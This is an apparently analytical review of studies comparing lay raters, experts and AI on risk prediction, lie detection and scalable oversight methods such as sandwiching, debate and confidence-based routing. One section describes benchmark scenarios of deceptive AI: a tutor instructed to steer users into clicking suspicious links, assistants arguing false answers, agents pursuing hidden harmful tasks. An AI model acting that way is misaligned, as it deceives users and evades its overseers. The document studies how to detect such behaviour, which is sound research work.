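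Stevenson and Doleac found that judges departed systematically from the recommendations, and interpret this as a sign that the judges had other objectives. For example, young people are more likely to reoffend, so a score will tend to rate them as higher risks, but a judge may consider them less to blame and give them a shorter sentence. If we evaluated that sentence only by whether the person reoffends, the judge would seem to have predicted badly.

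### Predicting is only part of deciding

Two people can agree on a defendant's risk and still reach different decisions. Suppose p is the probability of a new arrest, F is the harm of detaining someone unnecessarily, and M is the harm of releasing someone who is then arrested. If these are the only considerations, detention does less expected harm when:

**p > F / (F + M)**

If releasing someone who is then arrested is as bad as detaining someone unnecessarily, the threshold for detention is a 50% risk of arrest. If the mistaken release is twice as bad, the threshold falls to 33%, and if the unnecessary detention is twice as bad, it rises to 67%. Two judges who both predict a 60% risk can therefore decide differently, because a judge with a threshold of 67% would release the defendant and a judge with a threshold of 50% would not.

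Fogliato and colleagues' crowd workers may have been doing something similar when they predicted re-arrest for people whose chance of it they rated well below 50%, although the researchers also mention that many people struggle with probabilities. People's values may affect their answers even when they are asked only for a yes-or-no prediction.

At sentencing, a judge also has to consider more than the likelihood of re-arrest. Fogliato and colleagues analysed real sentencing decisions and found that judges' choices about prison depended on both the seriousness of the crime and the likelihood of re-arrest. A crowd worker asked to predict re-arrest is right to ignore the seriousness of a crime when it doesn't help the prediction, but a judge still has to take it into account.

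Experiments can ask lay people to make decisions with several aims. Green and Chen (2020) studied such decisions in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* and warned that showing officials a risk score could shift public policy in ways nobody had debated. Such decisions are closer to a judge's task than pure prediction is, but the participants did not have to answer for what happened to a real defendant.

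Judges do have to answer for their decisions, and this seems to affect them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed. The judges' skill at prediction is unlikely to have changed with the elections.

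Recommendations can also change decisions without giving judges any new information about risk. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation and found that a lenient one increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. The algorithm's predictions had not changed, as McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*. One possible reason for the effect is that a recommendation makes leniency less risky for the judge, who can point to it if the defendant is arrested again. This reason doesn't apply to crowd workers who see only a probability, because they have no recommendation to point to and don't answer to the public.

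### Which crowd findings held for judges

Crowd studies best predicted that risk scores would have little effect on judges' accuracy. Crowd workers did worse than the score even when they could see it, and the Dane County judge made about as many mistakes with the PSA as without it. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, concludes that these tools have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions. Judges and crowd workers also both kept many of their own answers. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score, which recommended immediate release without payment for 90% of defendants. Green and Chen report that the share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, before falling back towards its earlier level.

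Crowd studies did not reliably predict how judges' accuracy would compare with that of risk scores. Crowd workers were usually less accurate than the scores, but the Dane County judge was probably at least as accurate as the PSA. The direction of the errors also differed. Lin and colleagues' workers overestimated risk when re-arrest was rare, whereas the Dane County judge was usually more lenient than the PSA when they disagreed. Some of that leniency may reflect how strict the PSA's formula is, since turning a risk estimate into a recommendation for cash bail is a policy choice.

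Judges at sentencing are supposed to consider more than the chance of re-arrest, which probably explains much of the gap between them and crowd workers. At bail, the court's aims are closer to the crowd worker's task, so the poor overrides that Angelova and colleagues found are stronger evidence of poor prediction. But a judge who overrides a score for reasons unrelated to risk would look no better than chance on a measure of misconduct, even if the judge could predict misconduct well. The court studies recorded judges' decisions but not their predictions about each defendant, so they cannot show how much of the difference comes from skill.

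## Why is detecting deception a different case?

Detecting deception is unusual because professionals seem hardly better at it than other people. People who judge a stranger's honesty without help do only slightly better than chance, and so do police officers and others who assess credibility for a living. Replacing crowd workers with professionals in a deception experiment would therefore change unaided accuracy very little. The results could still be a poor guide to practice, because at work professionals can question people and check their stories, and lies are usually much rarer than in the laboratory.

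### How well people detect lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 reports of experiments in which 24,483 people judged the honesty of 4,435 others. In a typical experiment, about 41 judges each assessed 16 statements by different speakers, most often on video with sound. Each statement lasted a little under a minute. On average, judges were right 54% of the time. The best group averaged 73%, and fewer than one group in seven averaged more than 60%.

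Judges recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, a tendency to believe people that psychologists call truth bias. Seeing the speaker didn't help much. Judges were about 50.5% accurate with silent video, 53% with sound alone and 54% with both. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people who can't hear the words rely on a stereotype of the liar as tense and guilty, which fits many honest people too.

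The judges included 2,842 people whose jobs are thought to make them good at spotting lies. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) cites the meta-analysis as evidence that such expertise does not significantly improve detection. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) also reports that presumed experts do no better than others, and adds that individuals barely differ in this ability. The speaker's apparent credibility matters more. Bond and DePaulo found in a follow-up analysis that people believed liars who seemed credible more often than honest speakers who did not, according to Science News' *Lie defectives*.

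Hartwig and Bond describe two common explanations for this poor performance. People may look for the wrong signs, or liars may show too few signs for anyone to detect them. Practice could correct the first problem, but only if people learned when they were wrong, and a detective who believes a good liar may never find out. If the second explanation is right, practice can't help, because the information isn't there.

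Experts did better than lay people in an experiment mentioned by Loconte and colleagues, which used transcripts of interviews that included unexpected questions. Experts were 59.4% accurate and lay people 54.7%, but machine-learning models were well ahead of both, scoring between 69% and 77% on the same task. Researchers in the blood-vessel study could find volunteers who were clearly better than the AI, but there may be almost no one like that to recruit for studies of lie detection.

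### What the experiments leave out

Critics object that people in these experiments have little reason to lie well. A student who lies about a film for course credit may not behave like a suspect facing prison. Bond and DePaulo could partly test this because speakers had some incentive to be believed in about 40% of the groups they analysed. In experiments that varied the incentive directly, lies by motivated speakers were slightly easier to spot. Across the whole literature, though, judges were 53.4% accurate with unmotivated speakers and 53.9% accurate with motivated ones.

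Judges also believed motivated speakers less often overall, which suggests that people who badly want to be believed can look dishonest even when they are telling the truth. But a laboratory incentive is much weaker than the threat of prison, so these comparisons can't establish what happens in a police interview.

Another objection is that the experiments remove the context that people normally use. Bond and DePaulo included only experiments in which judges assessed strangers without training or special aids. Even a little context seems to help, as judges who had already seen or heard the speaker were 55.9% accurate, compared with 52.3% for those who had not. Loconte and colleagues report that people can reach about 70% accuracy with structured methods of analysing statements or with interview techniques such as the strategic use of evidence.

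The finding that experience adds little therefore applies to judging strangers from short statements. A detective with a case file and an hour to ask questions may still do better than a student. Similarly, the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did better when they had the patient's history.

### Fake hotel reviews

Researchers often use online reviews to test AI advice about deception, and the fake-review example in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis comes from this research. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) used 800 genuine TripAdvisor reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 fakes that earlier researchers had paid Mechanical Turk workers to write. They trained a simple AI on most of the reviews. Other Mechanical Turk workers then judged 20 of the remaining reviews each, in groups of 80 that received different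 kinds of help.

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The review alone | 51.1% |
| The AI's verdict | 61.9% |
| The verdict and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The verdict and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| The verdict and a statement that the AI is 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| (AI alone) | 87.0% |

Participants improved mainly because they followed the AI more often. Those who saw highlighted words agreed with it on 78.7% of reviews. If they had agreed with it on a random 78.7% of reviews, they would have been right 71.2% of the time, close to the 72.5% they achieved. Highlighting random words also made participants follow the AI more. So did telling them that it was only 50% accurate, compared with saying nothing about its accuracy.

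One participant had managed a hotel when he was young and read many comment cards from guests. He guessed that he had got between 11 and 15 of the 20 reviews right, but he got 10. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how seemingly relevant experience can raise someone's confidence without improving their judgment. Participants in general underestimated their scores more often than they overestimated them.

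Lai, Liu and Tan tried to teach people the patterns instead in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020). Participants went through a tutorial before judging reviews. Some tutorials gave guidelines from earlier research, such as that fake reviews use more superlatives and mention things outside the hotel more often, like a husband or a business trip. Others used examples chosen to show what the AI had learned. The researchers found no significant difference between the kinds of tutorial and concluded that all were similarly effective.

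Such patterns may not hold outside the dataset. A fraudster who read the guidelines could leave out the superlatives, and Lai and Tan point out that someone could copy a genuine review word for word, which would make the deception impossible to detect from the text alone. A professional investigator would probably also look at who posted the review, which neither the AI nor the crowd workers could do.

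### People who overrule a lie detector

People judging whether statements are deceptive have sometimes failed to benefit from AI advice. Loconte and colleagues describe an experiment from *How humans impair automated deception detection performance* (Kleinberg and Verschuere, 2021), in which a machine-learning model was 69% accurate. People could either overrule the model completely or adjust its judgments within limits. Their involvement did not improve on the model and brought accuracy back to chance.

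Loconte and colleagues wanted to know whether people would use such advice better if they knew how accurate and how confident the AI was. They analysed data from 373 Prolific users, after excluding about a quarter of recruits, mostly for failing attention checks. Each participant read ten statements, half of them deceptive, about events such as an operation or a car accident. Participants judged each statement on a slider, and another slider above it showed the AI's verdict and confidence. The AI was fictitious, and the researchers set its verdicts to be right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others. They told participants which accuracy to expect.

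Participants gave a rating between "lie" and "truth", so the researchers measured performance with AUC, as in the chest X-ray experiment. Here AUC is the probability that someone rates a randomly chosen true statement as more truthful than a randomly chosen lie, not the percentage of right answers. Guessing still gives 0.5.

| | AI alone | People with its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI | 0.90 | 0.76 |
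| Weak AI | 0.54 | 0.57 |

People with the strong AI did much worse than they would have by copying it. The small difference between people with the weak AI and the weak AI alone was not statistically significant. Nobody judged the statements without advice, so the experiment can't show how much the strong AI helped. Bond and DePaulo's pooled results roughly correspond to an AUC of about 0.57 for unaided people. By that estimate, participants with the weak AI probably did about as well as they would have alone, and those with the strong AI probably did much better. If so, the experiment is another case of augmentation without complementarity.

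### Why people resist accusations

Participants disagreed with the AI most when it classified a statement as deceptive. On average, they rated these statements 19 points more truthful than the AI did on a 100-point scale, but they rated statements it classified as true only 5 points less truthful. The gap was larger when the AI was more confident that a statement was deceptive. Loconte and colleagues had expected people to follow an accurate AI more closely when it was confident.

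They offer several reasons. According to truth-default theory, people assume that others are honest until something makes them suspicious, because most people are honest most of the time. A number on a slider may not be enough to overcome that assumption, since it doesn't explain what is wrong with the story. Accusing an honest person also has negative social consequences. Bond and DePaulo similarly argue that people excuse their own lies but treat other people's as signs of bad character. Calling a statement a lie therefore means calling its author a liar, which people are reluctant to do.

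Some participants also overrated themselves. Those who thought they were better than the AI tended to move further from its ratings, although the correlation was modest (0.34).

Part of the effect of confidence may come from the scale itself. Suppose a participant ignores the AI and rates every statement 60 out of 100 for truthfulness. Their rating would be 15 points from a hesitant accusation at 45 and 55 points from a confident one at 5. The larger gap would look like a stronger aversion to confident accusations, even though the participant hadn't reacted to them. Real participants did react to the AI, since those with the strong AI did much better. But without ratings from people who saw no advice, we can't tell how much they rejected accusations and how much they weren't persuaded by them.

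People may be more likely to accept a prediction that someone is lying if they chose to see it. Loconte and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by von Schenk and others in which participants who chose to see a lie-detection algorithm's predictions were more likely to follow them when they labeled a statement a lie than participants who saw the predictions automatically. An insurance investigator who runs a claim through a detector has chosen to look for fraud, and may be less trusting than a Prolific user with no stake in the answer. The two may therefore respond differently to the same prediction even if they are equally accurate at spotting lies.

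### When lies are rare

Most laboratory experiments use equal numbers of lies and truths. In Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, 343 of the 384 groups of judges saw an even split. This is convenient for researchers because guessing gives 50% accuracy, but the resulting performance profiles can be very misleading where lies and truths are not equally common.

A hypothetical detector catches 80% of lies (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of true statements (its specificity). The table shows its results on 1,000 statements when half are lies and when 5% are. The bottom row instead uses the meta-analysis's average rates, with 47% of lies and 61% of truths correctly identified.

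| | Half are lies | One in twenty is a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Lies the detector catches | 400 | 40 |
| True statements it wrongly flags | 100 | 190 |
| Share of its accusations that are right | 80% | 17% |
| Detector's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy of someone who believes everyone | 50% | 95% |
| Accuracy of an average unaided judge | 54% | 60% |

The detector is equally good at telling lies from truths in both columns, but its accusations are much less reliable when lies are rare because there are far more honest people to accuse by mistake. In the laboratory, someone who dismissed an accusation would usually be under-relying on good advice. When one statement in twenty is a lie, 83% of the accusations are false, so dismissing one would usually be right.

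The accuracy gap between a person and the detector can even reverse when lies are rare. Someone who believes everyone is 30 points less accurate than the detector in the laboratory, but 15 points more accurate when lies are rare. That person never catches a liar, so accuracy alone is a poor reason to prefer them. A bank might reasonably want to review 230 flagged claims to find 40 frauds, but a court could not convict people on that basis.

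Real people probably adjust too. Someone who rarely encounters lies may become more trusting, so the average judge's 47% and 61% might change. Loconte and colleagues report that the accuracy of computer models for detecting lies ranges from about 60% to 90%, and that the models often do badly on kinds of statement they were not trained on. An employer would need to measure the accuracy of both its staff and the detector on its own mix of cases.

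### Can people catch a deceptive AI?

Researchers also want to know whether people can help detect deception by AI systems. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, as part of a larger experiment with 1,886 items from nine sources. They compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with 420 Prolific users. These users came from a pool experienced in evaluating AI models, but Xu and colleagues describe them as lay raters, and none were recruited as domain experts. Raters could use the internet and other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, so the "unassisted" condition still allowed some help.

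At least three raters answered each item, and GPT-5-mini answered each one 20 times. The accuracies below are for the raters' most common answer and the model's most common answer, on the 60% of items kept for testing.

| Source | Task | Raters | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | Short factual questions | 81.7% | 98.3% |
| FACTS Search | Factual questions that need a search | 69.4% | 86.7% |
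| QuALITY | Questions about long texts | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| BIG-Bench | Varied reasoning problems | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| Hidden Agenda | Deceptive AI behaviour | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Web of Lies | Deceptive AI behaviour | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena | Deceptive AI behaviour | 42.2% | 57.8% |
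| All except SimpleQA | | 49.9% | 68.9% |

Xu and colleagues left SimpleQA out of the rest of the analysis because the AI had almost no errors for people to correct. On the other eight sources, the AI was 19 points more accurate than the raters overall. Raters were ahead only on Hidden Agenda, by one item out of 60. That lead depended on combining several people's answers, since individual raters were 77.8% accurate.

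### Where the deception items come from

In the three deception sets, raters read a record of an AI assistant's behaviour and answered whether it was suspicious. The paper's main text cites a dataset of conspiracy theories on Twitter as the source of Hidden Agenda and a study of false information in networks as the source of Web of Lies. These citations appear to be mistakes. According to the appendix, the transcripts came from Google DeepMind's tests for dangerous capabilities, and the appendix's descriptions match the tasks of the same names in *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on one of its models.

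In Hidden Agenda, people talked to what they thought was an ordinary tutor, but it had instructions to get them to do something else, such as click a suspicious link. In Web of Lies, an assistant argued for either right or wrong answers to factual questions. SHADE-Arena, a separate benchmark, gives AI agents a legitimate task and a hidden harmful one.

The way the researchers labelled these records makes the scores harder to interpret. They counted a Hidden Agenda conversation as deceptive only if the user had done what the assistant wanted. For the honest comparisons, they kept the opening of a real conversation and had another AI model write the rest, so a rater might have told the two apart by style rather than by spotting deception. In SHADE-Arena, a record counted as honest if the agent completed the legitimate task but not the harmful one. So an agent that tried to do harm and failed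 could count as honest, and a rater who noticed the attempt would be marked wrong.

About two-thirds of the deception items were deceptive, so always answering "suspicious" would have scored about 66%. The raters' combined answers were also right on about 66% of the test items across the three sets, and the AI was right on 73%. On SHADE-Arena, both did worse than this rule. They may still have been able to distinguish some deceptive records from honest ones, which the rule can't do, but accuracy alone doesn't show it. The rule would be nearly useless if deception were as rare as lies often are.

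### Why combining the raters and the AI gained so little

Xu and colleagues first tried confidence-based routing, which uses the AI's answer when its confidence is high and the raters' answer when it is low. The best version was 69.3% accurate, 0.4 points better than the AI alone, or about four items out of 952. The study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an improvement that small, barely more than the 5% chance of a false positive when there is no improvement. The result gives almost no evidence about whether routing helped.

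The raters were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items. Together with the overall accuracies, this implies that both were right on about 41%, only the AI on 28% and neither on 22%. Even someone who always chose correctly between the two answers would therefore have been right on only about 78%.

Routing fell far short of that limit because the AI's confidence was a poor guide to its mistakes. The researchers tried 39 ways of measuring or adjusting confidence, and on the deception items all had an AUC of about 0.5, meaning the AI was no more likely to be confident in a right answer than in a wrong one. Recalibrating the scores can't fix this, because they don't separate right answers from wrong ones. On a mix of items from all eight sources, the best measure reached an AUC of 0.81.

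Xu and colleagues nevertheless consider deception detection promising, because people and the AI made different mistakes. In Hidden Agenda, raters tended to notice social manipulation, while the AI noticed technical threats such as suspicious links. But this pattern needs confirmation, because the raters made only about 10 mistakes and the AI about 11. In SHADE-Arena, the raters and the AI disagreed on 60% of items. Given their accuracies, picking whichever was right each time they disagreed would give about 80% accuracy overall.

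Disagreement can overstate how much two judges would gain from combining their answers, though. If one judge calls everything suspicious and another calls everything innocent, they disagree on every item, and each item is judged correctly by one of them. Choosing perfectly between them would give 100% accuracy, even though neither can recognise deception. Some of the disagreement in SHADE-Arena may also reflect different thresholds for suspicion. The raters' low score on a set of mostly deceptive items would fit a tendency to see the AI's behaviour as innocent.

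### Showing raters the AI's answers

The researchers also tried two kinds of help on the items where the AI was least confident. In top-2 assistance, new raters saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Raters improved by 17.4 points on items the AI got right and by a non-significant 5.3 points on items it got wrong.

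Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, and raters did adopt the AI's suggestion in 61% of the cases where it was wrong. But they were no less accurate on those cases than raters without help, so many of them would probably have been wrong anyway. The help mostly failed to correct mistakes that raters also made without it, and there is little sign that it caused new ones.

Only 17 of the test items with this help were about deception. Judging by the published figures, individual accuracy on these items rose from about 51% to 69%, while the AI alone was right on 14 of the 17. Raters seem to have accepted some accusations they would not have made themselves. Every time they switched to the AI's correct answer on a deception item, the AI assistant in the record had been deceptive.

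The other method, subtask delegation, helped with some factual and reading questions but got none of the 17 deception items right. GPT-5-mini split each item into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about, left the rest to raters and combined everything into a final answer. On the deception items, it divided up the topic of the conversation instead of asking whether the assistant was suspicious. For example, it turned a conversation in which a tutor tried to get someone to click a malicious link into ten questions about gardening. The AI passed raters only 4% of the smaller questions in Hidden Agenda and 2.3% in SHADE-Arena, so they had little chance to correct this, and the 0% score doesn't measure their ability.

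### Human lies and deceptive AI behaviour

Detecting human lies and detecting deceptive AI behaviour may depend on different skills. Someone judging a human lie often has only a short statement from a stranger, while someone checking an AI agent may have a full record of what it did and can compare that record with the agent's instructions. Poor results on human lies therefore don't show that people will be poor at checking AI systems, and the raters' 83% on Hidden Agenda doesn't show that they could spot a human liar.

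People may also be less reluctant to accept an accusation against an AI assistant than one against a person who claims to have been in a car accident, because calling an assistant suspicious doesn't damage anyone's reputation. The raters' improvement with top-2 assistance is consistent with this, but it is based on very few items. Raters were also asked directly about suspicious behaviour, whereas the people in the original Hidden Agenda conversations thought they were talking to a tutor, and many did what the assistant steered them to do.

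Xu and colleagues warn that AI overseers can have the same blind spots as the systems they monitor. This problem doesn't arise when a model judges human statements, so we can't use its accuracy on that task to estimate how often it would miss the same things as another AI.

Experience is probably the most important difference for this literature. It helps police officers little when they judge whether strangers are lying in short statements, perhaps because there are few reliable signs of lying to learn. But there are established ways to recognise a malicious link or an unauthorised payment. The raters in Hidden Agenda tended to miss the technical threats, which a security specialist might have caught. Xu and colleagues did not test such specialists, and say the results could look very different with experts.

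## Can lay raters stand in for experts who check a stronger AI?

Lay raters can show how people behave when they check the work of an AI that outperforms them, which experts may increasingly have to do. But they are a poor guide to how well experts would do it, because an expert who falls short of an AI's accuracy by the same margin as a lay rater does may make different mistakes, know different things and have better ways to check an answer.

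### Using non-experts on purpose

Most crowd studies use lay people because they are cheap and easy to recruit. Researchers have another reason to use them when studying scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. If the AI outperforms lay people but not experts, experts can still provide the right answers. An experiment on the best specialists is hard to score if the AI outperforms them too, because nobody has a more reliable answer to compare theirs with.

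Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). The AI's ability lies between that of a less capable group of people and that of experts. The less capable group tries to get reliable work out of the AI without the experts' help, and the experts then judge the result. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound health advice from a language model without consulting a doctor or the medical literature, and doctors would then assess the advice.

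Cotra thinks methods that succeed in such tests have a good chance of working beyond the level of today's experts. If the same tools helped people of several levels of ability in several fields, she sees no particular reason they would stop working when an AI goes from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better.

One commenter on Cotra's post was less hopeful, and compared the non-expert to a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the contract is for but doesn't know the law. The commenter argued that an owner who was also a legal expert would usually get a much better contract, and that centuries of experience haven't solved this problem. Cotra also accepts that sandwiching doesn't directly address an AI that behaves well only because it is being trained.

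### The first sandwiching experiment

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version with two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level. The other asked about short stories of around 5,000 words, but participants had only five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Participants could chat with a language model before answering, and they learned the right answer after each question.

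| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone (best version) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of people with the AI | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the AI clearly outperformed both the AI alone and people alone, which is complementarity. But the results come from only eight people. The researchers hired ten and then left out the best participant on each task, because those two scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the AI. Leaving them out makes sense in a sandwiching experiment, which needs people who are weaker than the AI. However, they were the closest the sample came to experts, and the published results don't show whether the AI helped them. The researchers also used existing answer keys in place of expert judges, so no experts took part.

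The AI made participants more confident as well as more accurate. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. At its highest confidence level (99%), their combined vote was right only 81% of the time.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the exam data and found that participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the AI. They suggest that some of the gain came from participants simply giving their own answer when they knew it and copying the AI's when they didn't.

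Each question had four options, so people who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest would be right about 57% of the time, as participants were on their own. The AI's plain answers were also right 57% of the time. If people followed this rule, keeping the answers they knew and copying the AI on the rest, they would reach about 76%, almost exactly what participants achieved with the AI. This rough calculation is generous because it assumes that people always recognise what they know and that the AI does equally well on the questions they can't answer. Questioning the AI may therefore have helped too, but it isn't needed to explain the result.

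The rule works only while people know things that the AI doesn't, and Recchia and colleagues warn that this advantage shrinks as models improve. In their experiment, 192 Prolific users answered questions that needed specialist knowledge, on which GPT-4 was 75% accurate. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right. Reading its arguments for both possible answers made them more accurate when the AI was wrong, but gave no advantage overall. In a second experiment, people who checked the AI's answers online became more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones.

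### Judges who have not read the story

Other researchers had non-experts judge debates, in which two debaters argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems, assuming that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people, compared with 74% when they questioned a single person who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the people, the figures were 78% with debate and 80% with questioning, so debate had no detectable advantage.

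With stronger AI debaters, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did find a benefit from debate. Judges were 88% accurate after a debate, 78% after questioning a single AI and 60% with no help.

In both experiments, the debaters counted as "experts" only because they could read the story. Michael and colleagues' 19 participants, mostly students with debating experience, took turns judging and debating, so the judges as a group were as able as the debaters and lacked only the text. Khan and colleagues trained 30 judges and kept 21, based on how well they explained their answers and how often they agreed with one another. Neither group resembles a typical crowd, and both teams acknowledge that a stronger AI could reason better than its judges as well as have more information.

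The judges could also check part of what they were told, because the software marked which quotations came from the story. Khan and colleagues warn that without these marks a dishonest debater could invent a different plot. Verified quotations would help less in a dispute about physics, because a lay judge might not understand them.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) studied a gap in knowledge by having people judge debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries that required specialist knowledge. Their accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it. On related topics, it rose from 51% to 58%, which was not statistically significant. These judges ended up much less accurate than those in the story debates, although the questions were too different for a direct comparison.

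### The same gap with different errors

In these experiments, people were weaker than the AI because they lacked time, hadn't seen a text or didn't know the subject. Help that makes up for one of these disadvantages may do nothing for another, even when the accuracy gap is the same size. People with the same gap can also make different errors. In this invented example, a lay rater and an expert are each 70% accurate and check an AI that is 85% accurate.

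| | Lay rater | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68% | 58% |
| Only the human right | 2% | 12% |
| Only the AI right | 17% | 27% |
| Both wrong | 13% | 3% |
| Best possible result together | 87% | 97% |

The lay rater and the expert are both 15 points less accurate than the AI, but the expert could correct most of its mistakes, while the lay rater can correct very few. An experiment with the lay rater would make human checking look almost worthless.

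The reverse can happen if experts learned the same mistaken ideas as the AI. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 website specialists predicted which version of a web page had done better in tests with real visitors. They were right 48.5% of the time, about the same as chance. A majority vote didn't help (24 out of 50 correct) because the specialists mostly made the same mistakes. Together, all 15 provided about as much information as two independent people. AI models also shared the specialists' beliefs about what makes a page successful.

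Experts may also be able to check an answer that they couldn't have produced. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes a way to use specialists on questions that span several fields. A cardiologist might not be able to diagnose a patient but could rule out a heart condition. Someone without medical training might do equally badly at the diagnosis and also lack the knowledge to rule out a heart condition.

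### Giving people the cases where the AI is unsure

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested lay raters on a realistic oversight task. The raters judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had already judged each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the right answer.

The AI in this experiment was a version of Gemini trained to check facts. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict.

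The 475 Prolific users in the first wave had passed a screen for general competence but had not been screened for fact-checking ability. Without help, they were right 75.1% of the time on average, compared with 87.7% for the AI. Their majority vote was right on 80.6% of sentences according to the main text, although an appendix gives 84.7%. Unlike the website specialists, they were more accurate when their votes were combined, so their errors were at least partly independent.

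Jain and colleagues then tried confidence-based routing, which they call hybridization. They kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the raters' majority vote for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Routing raised accuracy on the full set to 89.3% and produced about 30 more right answers than the AI alone. The improvement was statistically significant, but the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

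Routing worked because the sentences on which the AI had low confidence were much harder for it but only somewhat harder for people. The published figures imply that the AI's accuracy fell from about 92% on the other sentences to 60.5% on these, while the majority vote's fell from about 82% to 71.3%. In the income experiment, people were never more accurate than the AI on the cases where it was unsure. One likely reason is that the fact-checkers could search for new evidence, while participants predicting incomes mostly had the same few attributes as the AI. Routing also needs a useful confidence score, which Xu and colleagues' AI lacked when it judged deceptive behaviour.

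We can learn little from this success about how people would oversee an AI that is better than they are at everything. Routing sent the raters the cases they handled better than the AI. If the AI had outperformed them on every kind of sentence, sending them cases would not have helped.

### Which kinds of help misled raters

The raters might do even better on the low-confidence sentences if the AI helped them, but its verdicts on those sentences were often wrong. Jain and colleagues divided more Prolific users into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked alone, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. These are the average individual accuracies on the 280 sentences:

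| What raters saw | All | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The figure of 45% follows from the others in its row.)

Search results with selected quotations were the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped even more when it was right but caused over-reliance when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

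Raters also over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict and confidence without reasoning, even though they were warned that it could be wrong and the confidence score was fairly well calibrated. When the AI was wrong, showing its verdict alone or its reasoning without a verdict did not significantly lower accuracy. Two opposing AI arguments, similar to a one-round debate, made no clear difference in either direction, and neither did search results without selected quotations. The raters may have ignored both.

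Jain and colleagues measured over-reliance against the accuracy of unaided raters on the same sentences, so mistakes that people would have made without the AI don't count. But the measure depends on whether the AI's final verdict was wrong, and some quotations behind a wrong verdict may still have been accurate and useful.

The benefit of quotations is less certain than it looks, because the researchers compared each of nine kinds of help with no help. A rough calculation suggests that even if none of the nine worked, the best would look this good by chance almost one time in five.

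Jain and colleagues repeated the condition with quotations to get enough answers for a majority vote, and opened it to everyone who had taken part before. The majority vote was now right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and routing reached 91.3% on the full set, significantly better than routing without help. The quotations may not explain all of the improvement, because some of these raters had already practised the task.

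### What practice changed

A third wave of the experiment used the same pool of raters after they had gained more practice, some of it on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Their average accuracy without help on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. They were still less accurate than the AI, but the gap had narrowed from about 12.6 percentage points to 5.

Routing still worked, and reached 90.3% with unaided raters. The quotations that had been useful before no longer made a significant difference. Showing raters everything, including verdicts and confidence, now lowered their accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

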